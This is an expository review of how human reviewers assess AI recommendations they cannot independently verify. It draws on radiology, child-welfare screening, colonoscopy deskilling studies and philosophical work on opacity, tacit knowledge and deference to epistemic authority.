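# How human reviewers judge AI recommendations they cannot independently check

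## Reviewing a recommendation that cannot be checked

Many organisations have a person review an AI system's recommendations before they take effect. A recommendation may be a score, a label, a diagnosis, a proposed action or a written report. The reviewer has authority over the decision and can accept, change or reject the recommendation. This safeguard makes sense only if the reviewer can catch the system's mistakes. In many settings, the reviewer has no independent check, meaning they cannot establish that a recommendation is right without relying on the system that made it. They must then rely on practical understanding, the skill and knowledge gained from doing the work, which guides their judgement of a case but does not prove the answer.

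Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, followed radiologists at a large US teaching hospital who read each mammogram before clicking a button to display an AI tool's output. The tool outlined each spot it classified as malignant but gave no reasons. In most cases its marks disagreed with the radiologist's own reading. One radiologist, Dr. C, could not see why the tool had marked some calcifications (small deposits of calcium, sometimes an early sign of cancer) and not others, because they all looked identical to her. If a radiologist accepts such a mark, the patient has to return for tests, which bring worry and cost. If she overrides it, meaning that she departs from the recommendation, a cancer may go untreated. A biopsy would often settle the matter, but the radiologist's decision includes whether to order one. She could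 also accept the mark out of deference, which means accepting a recommendation because of its source and not because one has seen that it is right.

AI is more established in radiology than in any other part of medicine, according to Knowable Magazine, but people also review AI recommendations outside medicine, and European law often requires them to. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a review for the French data protection authority, describes how judges in the United States see risk scores from a program called COMPAS when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Child-protection agencies use algorithms to help hotline staff decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. Poland's job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories of support, and advisers were formally allowed to override it.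 An insurance claims handler, an admissions officer with a ranked list of applicants and a programmer with code from an AI agent are in the same position whenever they must sign off on output they cannot test.

### Why a check may be unavailable

The most obvious obstacle is lack of time. The breast radiologists whom Lebovitz and her colleagues observed each evaluated over 100 patients a day and spent, on average, less than three minutes on a case. Managers can also create the shortage. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, gives the example of Australia's Robodebt scheme. A computer compared tax records with the income that welfare claimants had declared, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed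 them without reviewing them properly because their targets rewarded volume.

Sometimes more time would not help the reviewer, because the data are missing. A chest radiologist at the same US hospital suspected a nodule behind two ribs, where the scan gave no good view of it. The system can also lack facts about a case that the reviewer has, which are called private information. For example, a judge hears and sees things in a courtroom that no database holds, and these may be a good reason to disagree with a score.

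A reviewer with ample time and data may still lack the skill to use them. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers consult a scale that predicts severe violence by an intimate partner, and the EDPS cites reports that many of them had too little training to interpret its output. Lack of skill and lack of time can overlap. Ferreira points out in *Inscrutable processes* that a patient could in principle check a doctor's advice by training in medicine, but that the time and effort rule this out in practice.

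Opacity is the reviewer's inability to follow how the system reached its output. The standard definition comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009), which calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time when that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. The process is *essentially* opaque when the person's nature makes it impossible ever to know them all. Opacity in this sense depends on the person and the time, so a tool may be opaque to a radiologist and somewhat less so to the engineer who built it. Large neural networks are essentially opaque to everyone, since no human can track and weigh millions of parameters.

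Philosophers dispute the details of this definition of opacity. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds it too narrow, and Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in machine learning does not arise from any limitation of the person. A 2026 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber defines opacity more practically as an inability to survey the steps in time for the decision, which involves a trade-off between the value of the output and the effort of examining the steps. The post adds that human minds are often opaque to one another in the same way. The practical definition is probably the one that matters to a reviewer with three minutes. Barot gives the typical case, in which a reviewer would usually have to redo the inference behind a numerical score to judge whether the score is valid and to propose a better one.

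Reviewers may find out late, or never, whether they or the tool were right. The mammogram readers did not get full feedback on patients' health over time, so nobody could say whether ignoring the tool had led to better treatment. In one case, a radiologist recalled a patient because of a lesion that the tool had not marked. A week later, a colleague looked at new images and judged the area benign. That judgement favours the tool, but only years of follow-up could confirm that the area was benign.

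In other fields, the decision itself determines whether anyone can observe the outcome, which statisticians call the problem of selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of bail. If a defendant stays in jail until trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have come to court or committed another crime after release, which are the outcomes that risk scores are supposed to predict. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives examples from lending, where a bank observes repayment or default only on the loans it makes, and from hiring, where an employer sees the job performance only of the people it hires. In child welfare, as *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes, an agency learns whether a case leads to foster care only if someone first chose to investigate.

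The feedback judges receive is therefore lopsided. A judge may well hear about a released defendant who offends again, but will never learn which detained defendants would have caused no trouble. Suppose 1,000 defendants look alike on paper and a judge releases 800 of them, of whom 80 miss their court date. The failure rate among those released is 10 per cent. If all 1,000 had been released, the rate could have been anywhere from 8 per cent, if none of the 200 detained would have missed court, to 28 per cent, if all of them would have.

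An analyst can narrow that range by assuming that the detained defendants resemble the released ones with the same records. But the judge may have detained those 200 because of something the records leave out. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only partial results for cases where the decision-maker has such extra information. Its exact estimates require assuming, among other things, that the judge's choice is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded facts. The private information that makes a human reviewer worth having also makes it hard to find out whether the reviewer or the algorithm decides better.

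An explanation of the system's reasoning would address only the system's opacity. It would not give reviewers more time, show them what a rib hides in a medical image, or reveal what a detained person would have done if released.

### What a reviewer can still assess

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the reviewer's position in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper that EDPS quotes at length. An organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is working, which Bainbridge called an "impossible task". The operator cannot follow the computer's decisions in real time and can judge only whether they seem "acceptable".

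A reviewer who cannot verify a recommendation can still judge whether it is acceptable in other senses, by assessing the reliability of its source or its fit with the rest of the case. Verification means assessing the answer itself. A pathologist verifies a mark on a mammogram by examining tissue from a biopsy, and a benefits officer verifies a debt notice by adding up the claimant's payslips. Neither has to trust the AI system or understand how it works.

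Reviewers can judge the source of a recommendation by how often that system, or that kind of system, is right. People rely on such judgements in everyday life. Ferreira gives the example of a child who avoids a hot stove because her parents told her to, which keeps her safe even if she doesn't understand burns, as long as her parents are right about stoves. The method fails when the source's record comes from conditions unlike the present ones, or when it measures something other than what the reviewer needs to know.

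The children's radiologists at the US hospital faced the second difficulty when they used a tool that estimates a child's skeletal maturity, or "bone age", from a hand X-ray. In published tests, the tool had matched radiologists' verdicts of "normal" or "abnormal" more than 95 per cent of the time. At the hospital, its age estimate roughly agreed with the radiologist's first reading in only about a third of cases. Both figures can be right, because two readers can differ by a year and still both call a child normal. But the published figure was little help to a radiologist who put a boy's bone age between eight and nine when the tool put it close to ten. It also measured agreement with other radiologists, who may themselves be wrong. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, warn of the dangers of evaluating tools against such expert labels.

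Reviewers judge fit by asking whether a recommendation makes sense given everything else they know, which can quickly expose gross errors. EDPS recounts that Babylon Health's symptom checker, a chatbot used alongside a British general practice service, suggested "hysteria" as a possible explanation for a woman with a breast lump. A nurse who knew about the lump could reject that suggestion without any statistics.

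How well a recommendation fits the reviewer's understanding of the case is a poor guide when the error is plausible. Barot mentions text generators that insert an invented name or fact into an otherwise coherent passage. Fit also misleads when the reviewer has misunderstood the case, because the correct answer then seems odd. After repeated disagreements with the bone-age tool, one of the children's radiologists wondered aloud whether she knew how to read bone ages at all.

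Agreement between a reviewer and an AI tool can also mislead. Chest radiologists felt reassured when neither they nor their tool found a nodule, but both had examined the same scan, so both would miss a nodule hidden behind a rib. Two readings of one image are not independent the way a reading and a biopsy are.

When the recommendation is an action, it has to fit what the person affected wants as well as the facts. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, imagines a patient, Hannah, for whom a certain treatment would end an activity that matters greatly to her. Even if the system's prediction about that treatment is perfectly accurate, the treatment may still be wrong for her, so somebody has to consider the prediction together with what Hannah wants.

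### Average accuracy and the single case

Opacity does not prevent anyone from learning how accurate a system is. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set out the usual procedure. Developers divide their known data into a training set and a test set, fit the model on the first, and measure its average error on the second. For n test cases, with inputs x, true answers y and a loss L that scores each mistake, this average is

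(1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

A model's average error on a test set is a good estimate of its average error in use, provided that the test set is large enough and that cases in practice come from the same distribution. Nobody has to look inside the model to measure this error, so opacity does not affect the result. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, likewise hold that black boxes pose less of a problem for knowledge than many scholars believe. Holm reports that defenders of this view compare AI with drugs that doctors prescribe based on trial results, although no one knows how the drugs work.

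The procedure yields a track record, which cannot show which outputs are wrong. Suppose that a tool reads 1,000 scans, of which 900 are ordinary and 100 unusual, and that it is right on 99 per cent of the ordinary ones (891 scans) and 60 per cent of the unusual ones (60 scans). Its overall accuracy is 95.1 per cent. A radiologist who relies on that figure for an unusual scan trusts the tool far too much. Practical understanding helps if it lets her recognise the scan as unusual, because she can then use the lower figure. She still cannot tell whether the tool has read this particular scan correctly. *The Average Patient Fallacy*, an essay from Massachusetts General Hospital, argues that developers train models to do well overall, which favours common conditions, while the stakes are often highest for patients with rare ones.

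*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains why analysts cannot measure an individual patient's probability, even by using ever narrower groups. Every patient belongs to many groups at once, such as those defined by age, family history or tissue type, and the groups may have different rates. The data don't determine which group is the right one, and a group narrow enough to match the patient in every respect would contain nobody else. Analysts can still measure the average over a large group and refute a model whose predictions miss that average.

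Some philosophers conclude that a reliable model may still fail to give its user knowledge. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) compares the model's outputs to beliefs that rest on statistics alone, such as a lottery ticket holder's belief that her ticket will lose. She has excellent grounds for that belief, but many philosophers deny that she knows it before the draw. Reliabilist theories count a belief as justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, so under them a radiologist who accepts a good tool's mark may still be justified. However, the tool has to be reliable in her own clinic, where it is often less reliable than on curated test data.

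Justified belief is enough for many decisions. Ferreira argues that people should judge an inscrutable process directly by whether it achieves what they use it for, and doubts that any other measure is available. This is sound advice for a weather forecast, which people can check against the next day's weather. It is harder for a judge to apply to a risk score, because she has records of what the people she released went on to do, but no way to observe what the people she detained would have done.

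## What reviewers know from practice, and how they lose it

Reviewers who cannot check an AI recommendation still have their experience of the work. Whether they can use that experience to notice an error depends on what kind of knowledge it is, and philosophers have described it in several ways.

### Four accounts of practical understanding

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how from knowing that, most famously in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Knowing that is knowledge of facts, for example that cancers often have ragged edges, while knowing how is the ability to do something well. Ryle argued that acting intelligently cannot always require consulting a rule first, because people can consult a rule well or badly. If consulting it well required a second rule, using the second rule well would require a third, and nobody could ever begin.

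Ryle thought a skilled person is ready to notice and correct lapses, so knowing how to do something includes some ability to find errors. He also thought that judging a performance draws on the same skill as giving one, so a critic of embroidery has to know how to sew. This is a good enough description of how a senior radiologist checks a trainee, because both learned to read scans in the same way. But a neural network doesn't read a scan the way a radiologist does. Her skill lets her see that the tool's answer differs from the one she would give, but not which of them is wrong.

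Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, was interested in knowledge that people have but cannot put into words. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). His earlier book *Personal Knowledge* (1958) describes a medical student learning to read chest X-rays. At first the student sees only ribs and a heart, and suspects the experts of imagining the rest. After several weeks of looking at X-rays while the experts discuss them, he starts to see what they see, though no one has given him a rule for it.

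Tacit knowledge can alert a reviewer to an error, because a marked spot may look wrong to her before she can say why, but it won't give her a reason to offer a patient or a court. Polanyi also accepted that such a personal commitment may be mistaken. Her feeling that something is wrong therefore needs other support, such as a record of how often these feelings have been right.

In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom (*phronesis*), which concerns what it is good for people to do, from craft (*techne*), which is skill in making things, and from scientific knowledge, which deals with universal truths. He thought a young person could be an excellent mathematician but not practically wise, because practical wisdom requires experience of particular cases. He advised listening to the opinions of experienced people even when they cannot prove them. A practically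 wise doctor could see that a treatment did not suit what Holm's imagined patient Hannah cares about, but Aristotle would have left it to the craft of medicine to judge whether the system had predicted the treatment's effects accurately.

The fourth account, Stuart's *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, is the only one written with AI in mind. It holds that people understand a system pragmatically if and only if they have the skills to manipulate it robustly and successfully for their own goals, and deserve credit for having gained those skills. Skills differ from other abilities because people learn them through deliberate practice and have some control over when they use them. Finding a tumour on an X-ray is a skill in this sense, unlike ordinary eyesight, and Stuart counts it as understanding even in a radiologist who could not explain her method. He denies that current AI systems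 have pragmatic understanding, since they cannot be responsible for what they are able to do.

The system a person understands may be the AI tool itself. Someone who works with a tool learns what she can and cannot do with it, so she could in principle know when it goes wrong even if its inner workings stay opaque to her. This comes closest to what a reviewer needs. Stuart offers two versions of the definition, only one of which requires her to recognise that she has the skill, and does not choose between them. The choice matters for review because a reviewer who doubts a real skill may accept a wrong output. The children's radiologist who wondered whether she could read bone ages at all, for example, may have been reading them correctly.

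Stuart's definition also requires success, as does Ryle's knowing how. A reviewer who regularly fails to catch a tool's errors lacks the relevant understanding, however long she has been in the job. Twenty years of service is some evidence that a reviewer can spot bad outputs, but one would also want to see what she does with them.

### Three radiology departments

Starting in January 2019, Lebovitz and colleagues spent more than 500 hours over ten months observing 40 radiologists who diagnosed lung cancer or breast cancer or assessed bone age. They took notes on over 1,000 cases and held 33 interviews, 12 of them formal. Because the hospital trained students and junior doctors, the radiologists often explained their reasoning aloud, so the researchers could hear thinking that would normally go unspoken.

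All three tools used neural networks and had good published results. In all three departments, radiologists formed their own opinion before seeing the tool's output, which usually contradicted it without explanation. At first, this made them less certain. Only the chest radiologists, who were looking for lung cancer, regularly changed their diagnoses as a result.

Lebovitz and colleagues call the chest radiologists' method "AI interrogation practices". It built on how the radiologists already searched a CT scan, which shows the chest as a stack of slices. A radiologist went through the thicker slices first and then the thinner ones, looking for small white circles. When she found one, she scrolled through the neighbouring slices. A circle that continued along a path was probably a blood vessel, while one that ended abruptly was probably a nodule. She could also change the contrast to see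 the tissue's density more clearly.

She then clicked an icon, and the display jumped to the first spot the tool had circled. If she had not marked that spot herself, she zoomed in and examined it the same way, scrolling back and forth and adjusting the contrast to judge its size, shape and density. If the patient had earlier scans, she checked whether the spot had changed. By this point she usually had her own idea of what the tool had responded to. Dr. F, for example, decided that two unexpected marks were bits of bone protruding into the chest that looked like nodules.

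The last step was to reconcile the two opinions. Faced with three marks he had not expected, Dr. T rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. The tool remained as opaque as before, but the radiologist now had an explanation of the spot based on evidence she could examine herself. The chest radiologists thought this was worth the extra time. When the tool failed to load one afternoon, Dr. V messaged and then phoned the technician, and only reluctantly wrote her report without it.

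The breast radiologists mostly dismissed their tool's marks after a brief second look. Many were on old scars or stable calcifications they had already judged harmless. They also disregarded the tool when it didn't mark an area that worried them, because they did not think a blank result could justify cancelling a biopsy. Years of this had persuaded most of them that checking the output was a waste of time, although some thought it helped with very dense breast tissue.

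To estimate a bone age, a radiologist compares one X-ray of the child's hand with a textbook that shows a standard hand for each year of age. When the AI tool disagreed, the radiologists went back to the same X-ray and textbook, and rarely changed their minds. The tool gave ages in years and months, but the textbook only had yearly pictures, so they could not relate a result like 11 years 8 months to what they knew. Developers can produce maps showing which parts of an X-ray contributed most to a result, but the hospital had not installed them.

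Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that radiologists are more likely to question a tool if it reduces their uncertainty, if they have time, and if their other equipment gives them something further to examine. A CT scan offers far more to examine than a single X-ray. The breast radiologists had plenty of images but very little time. The bone-age radiologists had found the task fairly straightforward until the tool gave them reasons to doubt themselves. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers studied only three departments in one hospital, so they could not separate the effects of each condition.

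They also lacked the long-term outcomes that would show which department diagnosed best. Interrogating the tool made the chest radiologists more confident, but it is unclear whether it made them more accurate. Lebovitz and colleagues warn that radiologists who routinely change their judgments to match a tool's output may reproduce its errors. They add that staff who do not interrogate a tool either ignore it or accept it without much reflection, but in nearly all the cases they describe from the breast and bone-age departments, staff ignored it.

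### Learning a tool's habits in Allegheny County

The chest radiologists examined individual marks, but reviewers can also learn how a tool behaves across many cases. Since August 2016, staff on the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed the workers and analysed their past decisions.

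A caseworker gathers information about a report, assesses the risk to the child and recommends whether to investigate. She runs the tool only after making this recommendation. It gives a score from 1 to 20, which a supervisor sees before making the final decision. The version in use until November 2018 combined two models. One predicted whether somebody would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if the county did investigate. The screen showed only the highest score that either model gave to any child in the family.

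This order of work gives caseworkers a chance to learn, because they have already formed a view of the family when the score appears. They could notice some patterns in the tool's scores without knowing anything about its design. For example, the highest-scoring child determines the family's score. If each child had a 30 per cent chance of scoring in the high-risk range, and siblings' scores were independent, a family with one child would have a 30 per cent chance of a high score and a family with four would have a 76 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁴). Siblings' scores are surely related, so the real effect is smaller, but after enough calls a worker could notice that large families tend to score high.

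In interviews, the workers said they assessed each report as a whole, using all the information they had, and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations. A companion paper, Kawakami and colleagues' *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), reports that how much workers relied on the score depended on what they believed the tool could and could not do. They had little official information about how it produced its scores and formed these beliefs largely from seeing the scores in their daily work.

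Cheng and colleagues credit the workers' adjustments with narrowing the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases the county investigated. The gap was 9 percentage points with the workers deciding, and would have been 20 if the county had simply followed the tool. A smaller gap doesn't prove that the individual decisions were better. The tool predicted the outcomes it was built to predict more accurately than the workers did, although the workers were aiming at different outcomes.

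Beliefs that people form by watching scores can also go out of date. The first version of the tool considered whether a family received public assistance. In November 2018, the county introduced a second version that used birth records instead. A worker who had correctly learned in 2017 that families on benefits tended to score high could have kept correcting for it after the tool stopped using that information.

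### When intuition deserves trust

The main objection to all this is that experience makes people confident whether or not it makes them right. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman documented errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other experts whose quick decisions tended to work. They set out to settle their differences in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), and agreed that intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The setting must be regular enough that the cues a person can observe indicate what is happening or what will happen next, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Nurses who care for newborns can meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or forecast political events years ahead cannot. A person's confidence doesn't show whether the intuition is sound in either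 case.

In some settings, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was infecting the people whose illness he predicted.

Radiology is fairly regular because diseases alter tissue in similar ways from one patient to the next, although breast cancer varies a good deal. However, radiologists get limited feedback. They may get a biopsy result for a patient they send for further tests, but they often hear nothing about the cancers they miss. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman contrasts them with anaesthetists, who see the effects of their actions almost at once, and expects the anaesthetists to develop better intuitions.

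The departments that Lebovitz and colleagues studied differ in the feedback their radiologists get. One chest radiologist found a three-millimetre nodule, looked up the patient's scan from five years before, and saw the same nodule at the same size, so she concluded that it was benign. Earlier scans give chest radiologists slow feedback on what harmless nodules look like. Radiologists who assess bone age can compare their readings only with the textbook and other radiologists' opinions.

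A radiologist's impression of a diagnostic tool's accuracy should itself be tested. In the United States, a vendor cannot change such a tool after approval without getting the new version approved, so the tool's behaviour is stable. A breast radiologist also sees its marks dozens of times a day, so she can learn very well what it tends to mark. It is harder for her to learn which marks are wrong. The breast radiologists called marks "false positives" when they fell on areas the radiologists had just judged normal, so their low opinion of the tool rested partly on the judgements it was supposed to test.

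The same difficulty affects reviewers who come to agree with a tool. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examines radiologists who looked for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, while hospitals introduced an AI tool between 2019 and 2022. They agreed with the tool in 97 per cent of the cases where it found no clot, but in only 84 per cent of those where it found one. They rejected 30 per cent of the clots it detected in the first year, and fewer later. This fall could mean that they learned when the tool was right, or that they drifted into automation bias, the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary evidence.

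Child welfare meets both conditions less well than radiology does. The outcomes the tool predicts can take two years to appear, and the worker who took the call may never hear of them. Her decision also affects those outcomes, somewhat as in the typhoid story, because an investigation can lead to foster care. Because of selective labels, she has more chances to learn from investigations that find nothing than from calls she wrongly dismissed, and that could make her too sceptical of later reports.

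Kahneman and Klein observed that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their job and poor at others, without knowing which are which. A hotline worker may be good at recognising that a caller is confused, or that the records omit a grandmother who has moved in to help. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that Allegheny's workers were less likely to follow scores that a technical fault had miscalculated. But these skills do not give a worker the experience to predict foster care placements two years ahead, so her feeling about a family deserves much less weight on that question.

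### How skill fades

Even a reviewer with good intuitions may not keep them. Bainbridge's 1983 paper, which called monitoring automatic systems an impossible task, also explains why the people who do it get worse. Without use, physical skills deteriorate and knowledge becomes harder to recall. People also develop a working understanding of a process only by controlling it and seeing the results. Automation removes that practice, but operators must still step in when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that the first automated plants depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience.

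Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human involvement. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite research on experienced programmers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct once it passes its tests. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence concerns reduced effort while people are using AI. That evidence doesn't directly show that the same people become less capable when the AI is gone.

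*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a study by Casner and colleagues (2014), which found that airline pilots who relied on cockpit automation kept their hand-flying skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. If the same holds for reviewers who rely on AI, they could lose the skills they most need, because their work consists almost entirely of thinking.

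The most discussed medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancerous. AI tools can mark suspected growths on the screen. The doctor still has to find any growths the tool misses, so her detection rate without the tool is a fair measure of the skill she needs as a reviewer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined this rate at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. From then on, the date determined whether the tool was on or off, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

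The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 patients after (22.4 per cent). The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower after exposure to AI. The average number of adenomas per procedure fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

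Critics have questioned whether AI alone caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that comparing two three-month periods in one country cannot rule out seasonal variation or a change in the mix of patients. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible. A heavier workload may have contributed. The study counts 795 procedures before the tool arrived and 1,382 afterwards, 734 of them with AI, and busier doctors might find fewer growths regardless of the tool.

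van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accept the result but prefer to call it "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably spots growths, doctors practise spotting less and may give more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. The letter argues that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool is absent or misleading. But a reviewer is there precisely for the occasions when the tool misleads. In another letter published with it, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less over the bowel wall when AI was on. They suspect that doctors begin to look for the tool's markings instead of for growths. Budzyń and his co-authors replied that their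 study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs rigorous trials.

A Norwegian trial has since tested the idea. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the earlier study. This time the researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Among seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. The tool helped the less experienced doctors while they used it, but after adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant difference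 between the first and last phases in either group.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI phase were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This makes a drop as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one. The two teams also measured different things. The tool made no clear difference to the experienced Norwegians during use, so they may never have depended on it. On present evidence, a few months of using an AI tool may weaken an expert's unaided skill but does not reliably do so, and neither study followed doctors who had worked with AI for ten years.

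The risk is probably greater for people who are still learning. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) discusses experiments on how often people decline to commit to an answer. They did so 35 per cent of the time without AI, but 1 per cent of the time when AI advice appeared automatically, even though the researchers had chosen questions on which the advice was almost always wrong. Rewarding accuracy made people more willing to decline, but still far less willing than those without AI.

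Most real tools are usually right, and *The Capability Transfer* argues that this makes the problem worse in the long run. Deferring to a good tool is sensible in each decision, but a trainee who always defers never gets the unassisted practice that builds expertise. Bainbridge had the same worry about the second generation of operators. The argument is still theoretical, and *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* points out that earlier accounts leave open how long an organisation's capacity to check lasts and how long it takes to rebuild.

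### When outcomes contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether bad results alert physicians, recruited online, to a faulty tool. In the first experiment, 105 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, chose whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

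The labels were meaningless, because in each group 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. The difference between those rates put the drug's true effectiveness at 50 on the researchers' scale from 0 to 100. The physicians gave the drug to 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 per cent of the others. At the end they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the rest. Neither their general attitude to AI nor their view of this system's reliability significantly affected how often they gave the drug.

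The physicians' decisions helped hide the error. Because they treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, they would have seen about 65 per cent of that group recover (0.89 × 70 + 0.11 × 20), compared with about 48 per cent of the other group (0.56 × 70 + 0.44 × 20). The labels therefore seemed to predict who would get better. To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare recovery among treated patients in the two groups and ignore the overall recovery rates.

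In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians gave it to 78 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37 per cent of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct answer was zero for both. At those treatment rates, a typical physician would have seen about 16 "highly sensitive" patients and about 8 of the others recover after taking the drug. Each recovery looked like a success for the drug, although untreated patients recovered at the same rate.

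The physicians had the prompt, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein ask for, but it wasn't enough. Sixty patients are not long practice, though, and Vinas and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The physicians had no history or symptoms, so they could not use most of what they knew from their work. Nobody told them that the classification was untested, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, so some deference may have been reasonable. Deference is easier to defend in choosing whom to treat than in judging afterwards how well the drug had worked in the patients they had just seen.

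## How much weight the AI's recommendation deserves

Nobody told the physicians who treated Lyndsay syndrome how reliable their AI system was. Other reviewers often have a rough idea from published tests or past cases, and this evidence may suggest that the system is right more often than they are. A reviewer must then decide how much weight to give her own opinion when it conflicts with the recommendation. Philosophers have long argued about the same problem for laypeople who disagree with human experts, and several now apply their answers to AI.

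### The case for full deference

One answer is that the reviewer should set her own opinion aside and adopt the system's. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the argument for this mainly for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski adapted it to belief. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, holds that an authority's belief gives other people a "pre-emptive" reason, one that replaces their other reasons on the question instead of adding to them. She thinks people should treat a source this way when they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing it than by working the question out themselves. Zagzebski counts GPS systems as authorities, so her argument extends easily to an AI tool.

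Reviewers can remain aware of a reason that the AI's recommendation has replaced. Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) repeats Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light. The driver still knows that she is in a hurry, but if she accepts the law's authority, she does not weigh her hurry against the light. Similarly, a radiologist who defers fully to a tool may still think that a spot looks harmless, but she does not use that impression to make the diagnosis.

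The argument's premises are that the system makes fewer mistakes than the reviewer over some range of cases, and that mixing in her own opinion makes her less accurate than the system. Suppose she forms her own opinion, gives the system's answer some extra weight, and keeps her own answer only when she still finds it more convincing. She makes mistakes at the system's rate when she ends up agreeing with it but, Raz reasons, at her own, higher rate when she still disagrees. She is therefore less accurate overall than the system, and can match it only by letting its answer replace her reasons every time.

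Zagzebski also cites experiments on guessing, which Lackey describes. A light flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red otherwise, and the task is to predict the next flash. People tend to guess green about 75 per cent of the time, so they are right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Rats always choose green and are right 75 per cent of the time. A reviewer who usually follows a good tool but sometimes departs from it without any particular evidence makes the same mistake as the people in these experiments.

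Bjerring and Busch draw a similar conclusion for medicine in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*. They argue that if AI systems come to surpass practitioners in accuracy, reliability and knowledge, practitioners will have a *prima facie* professional obligation to align their verdicts with the systems'. Other considerations can outweigh a *prima facie* obligation, and Bjerring and Busch worry about how opaque systems would affect patients' part in decisions.

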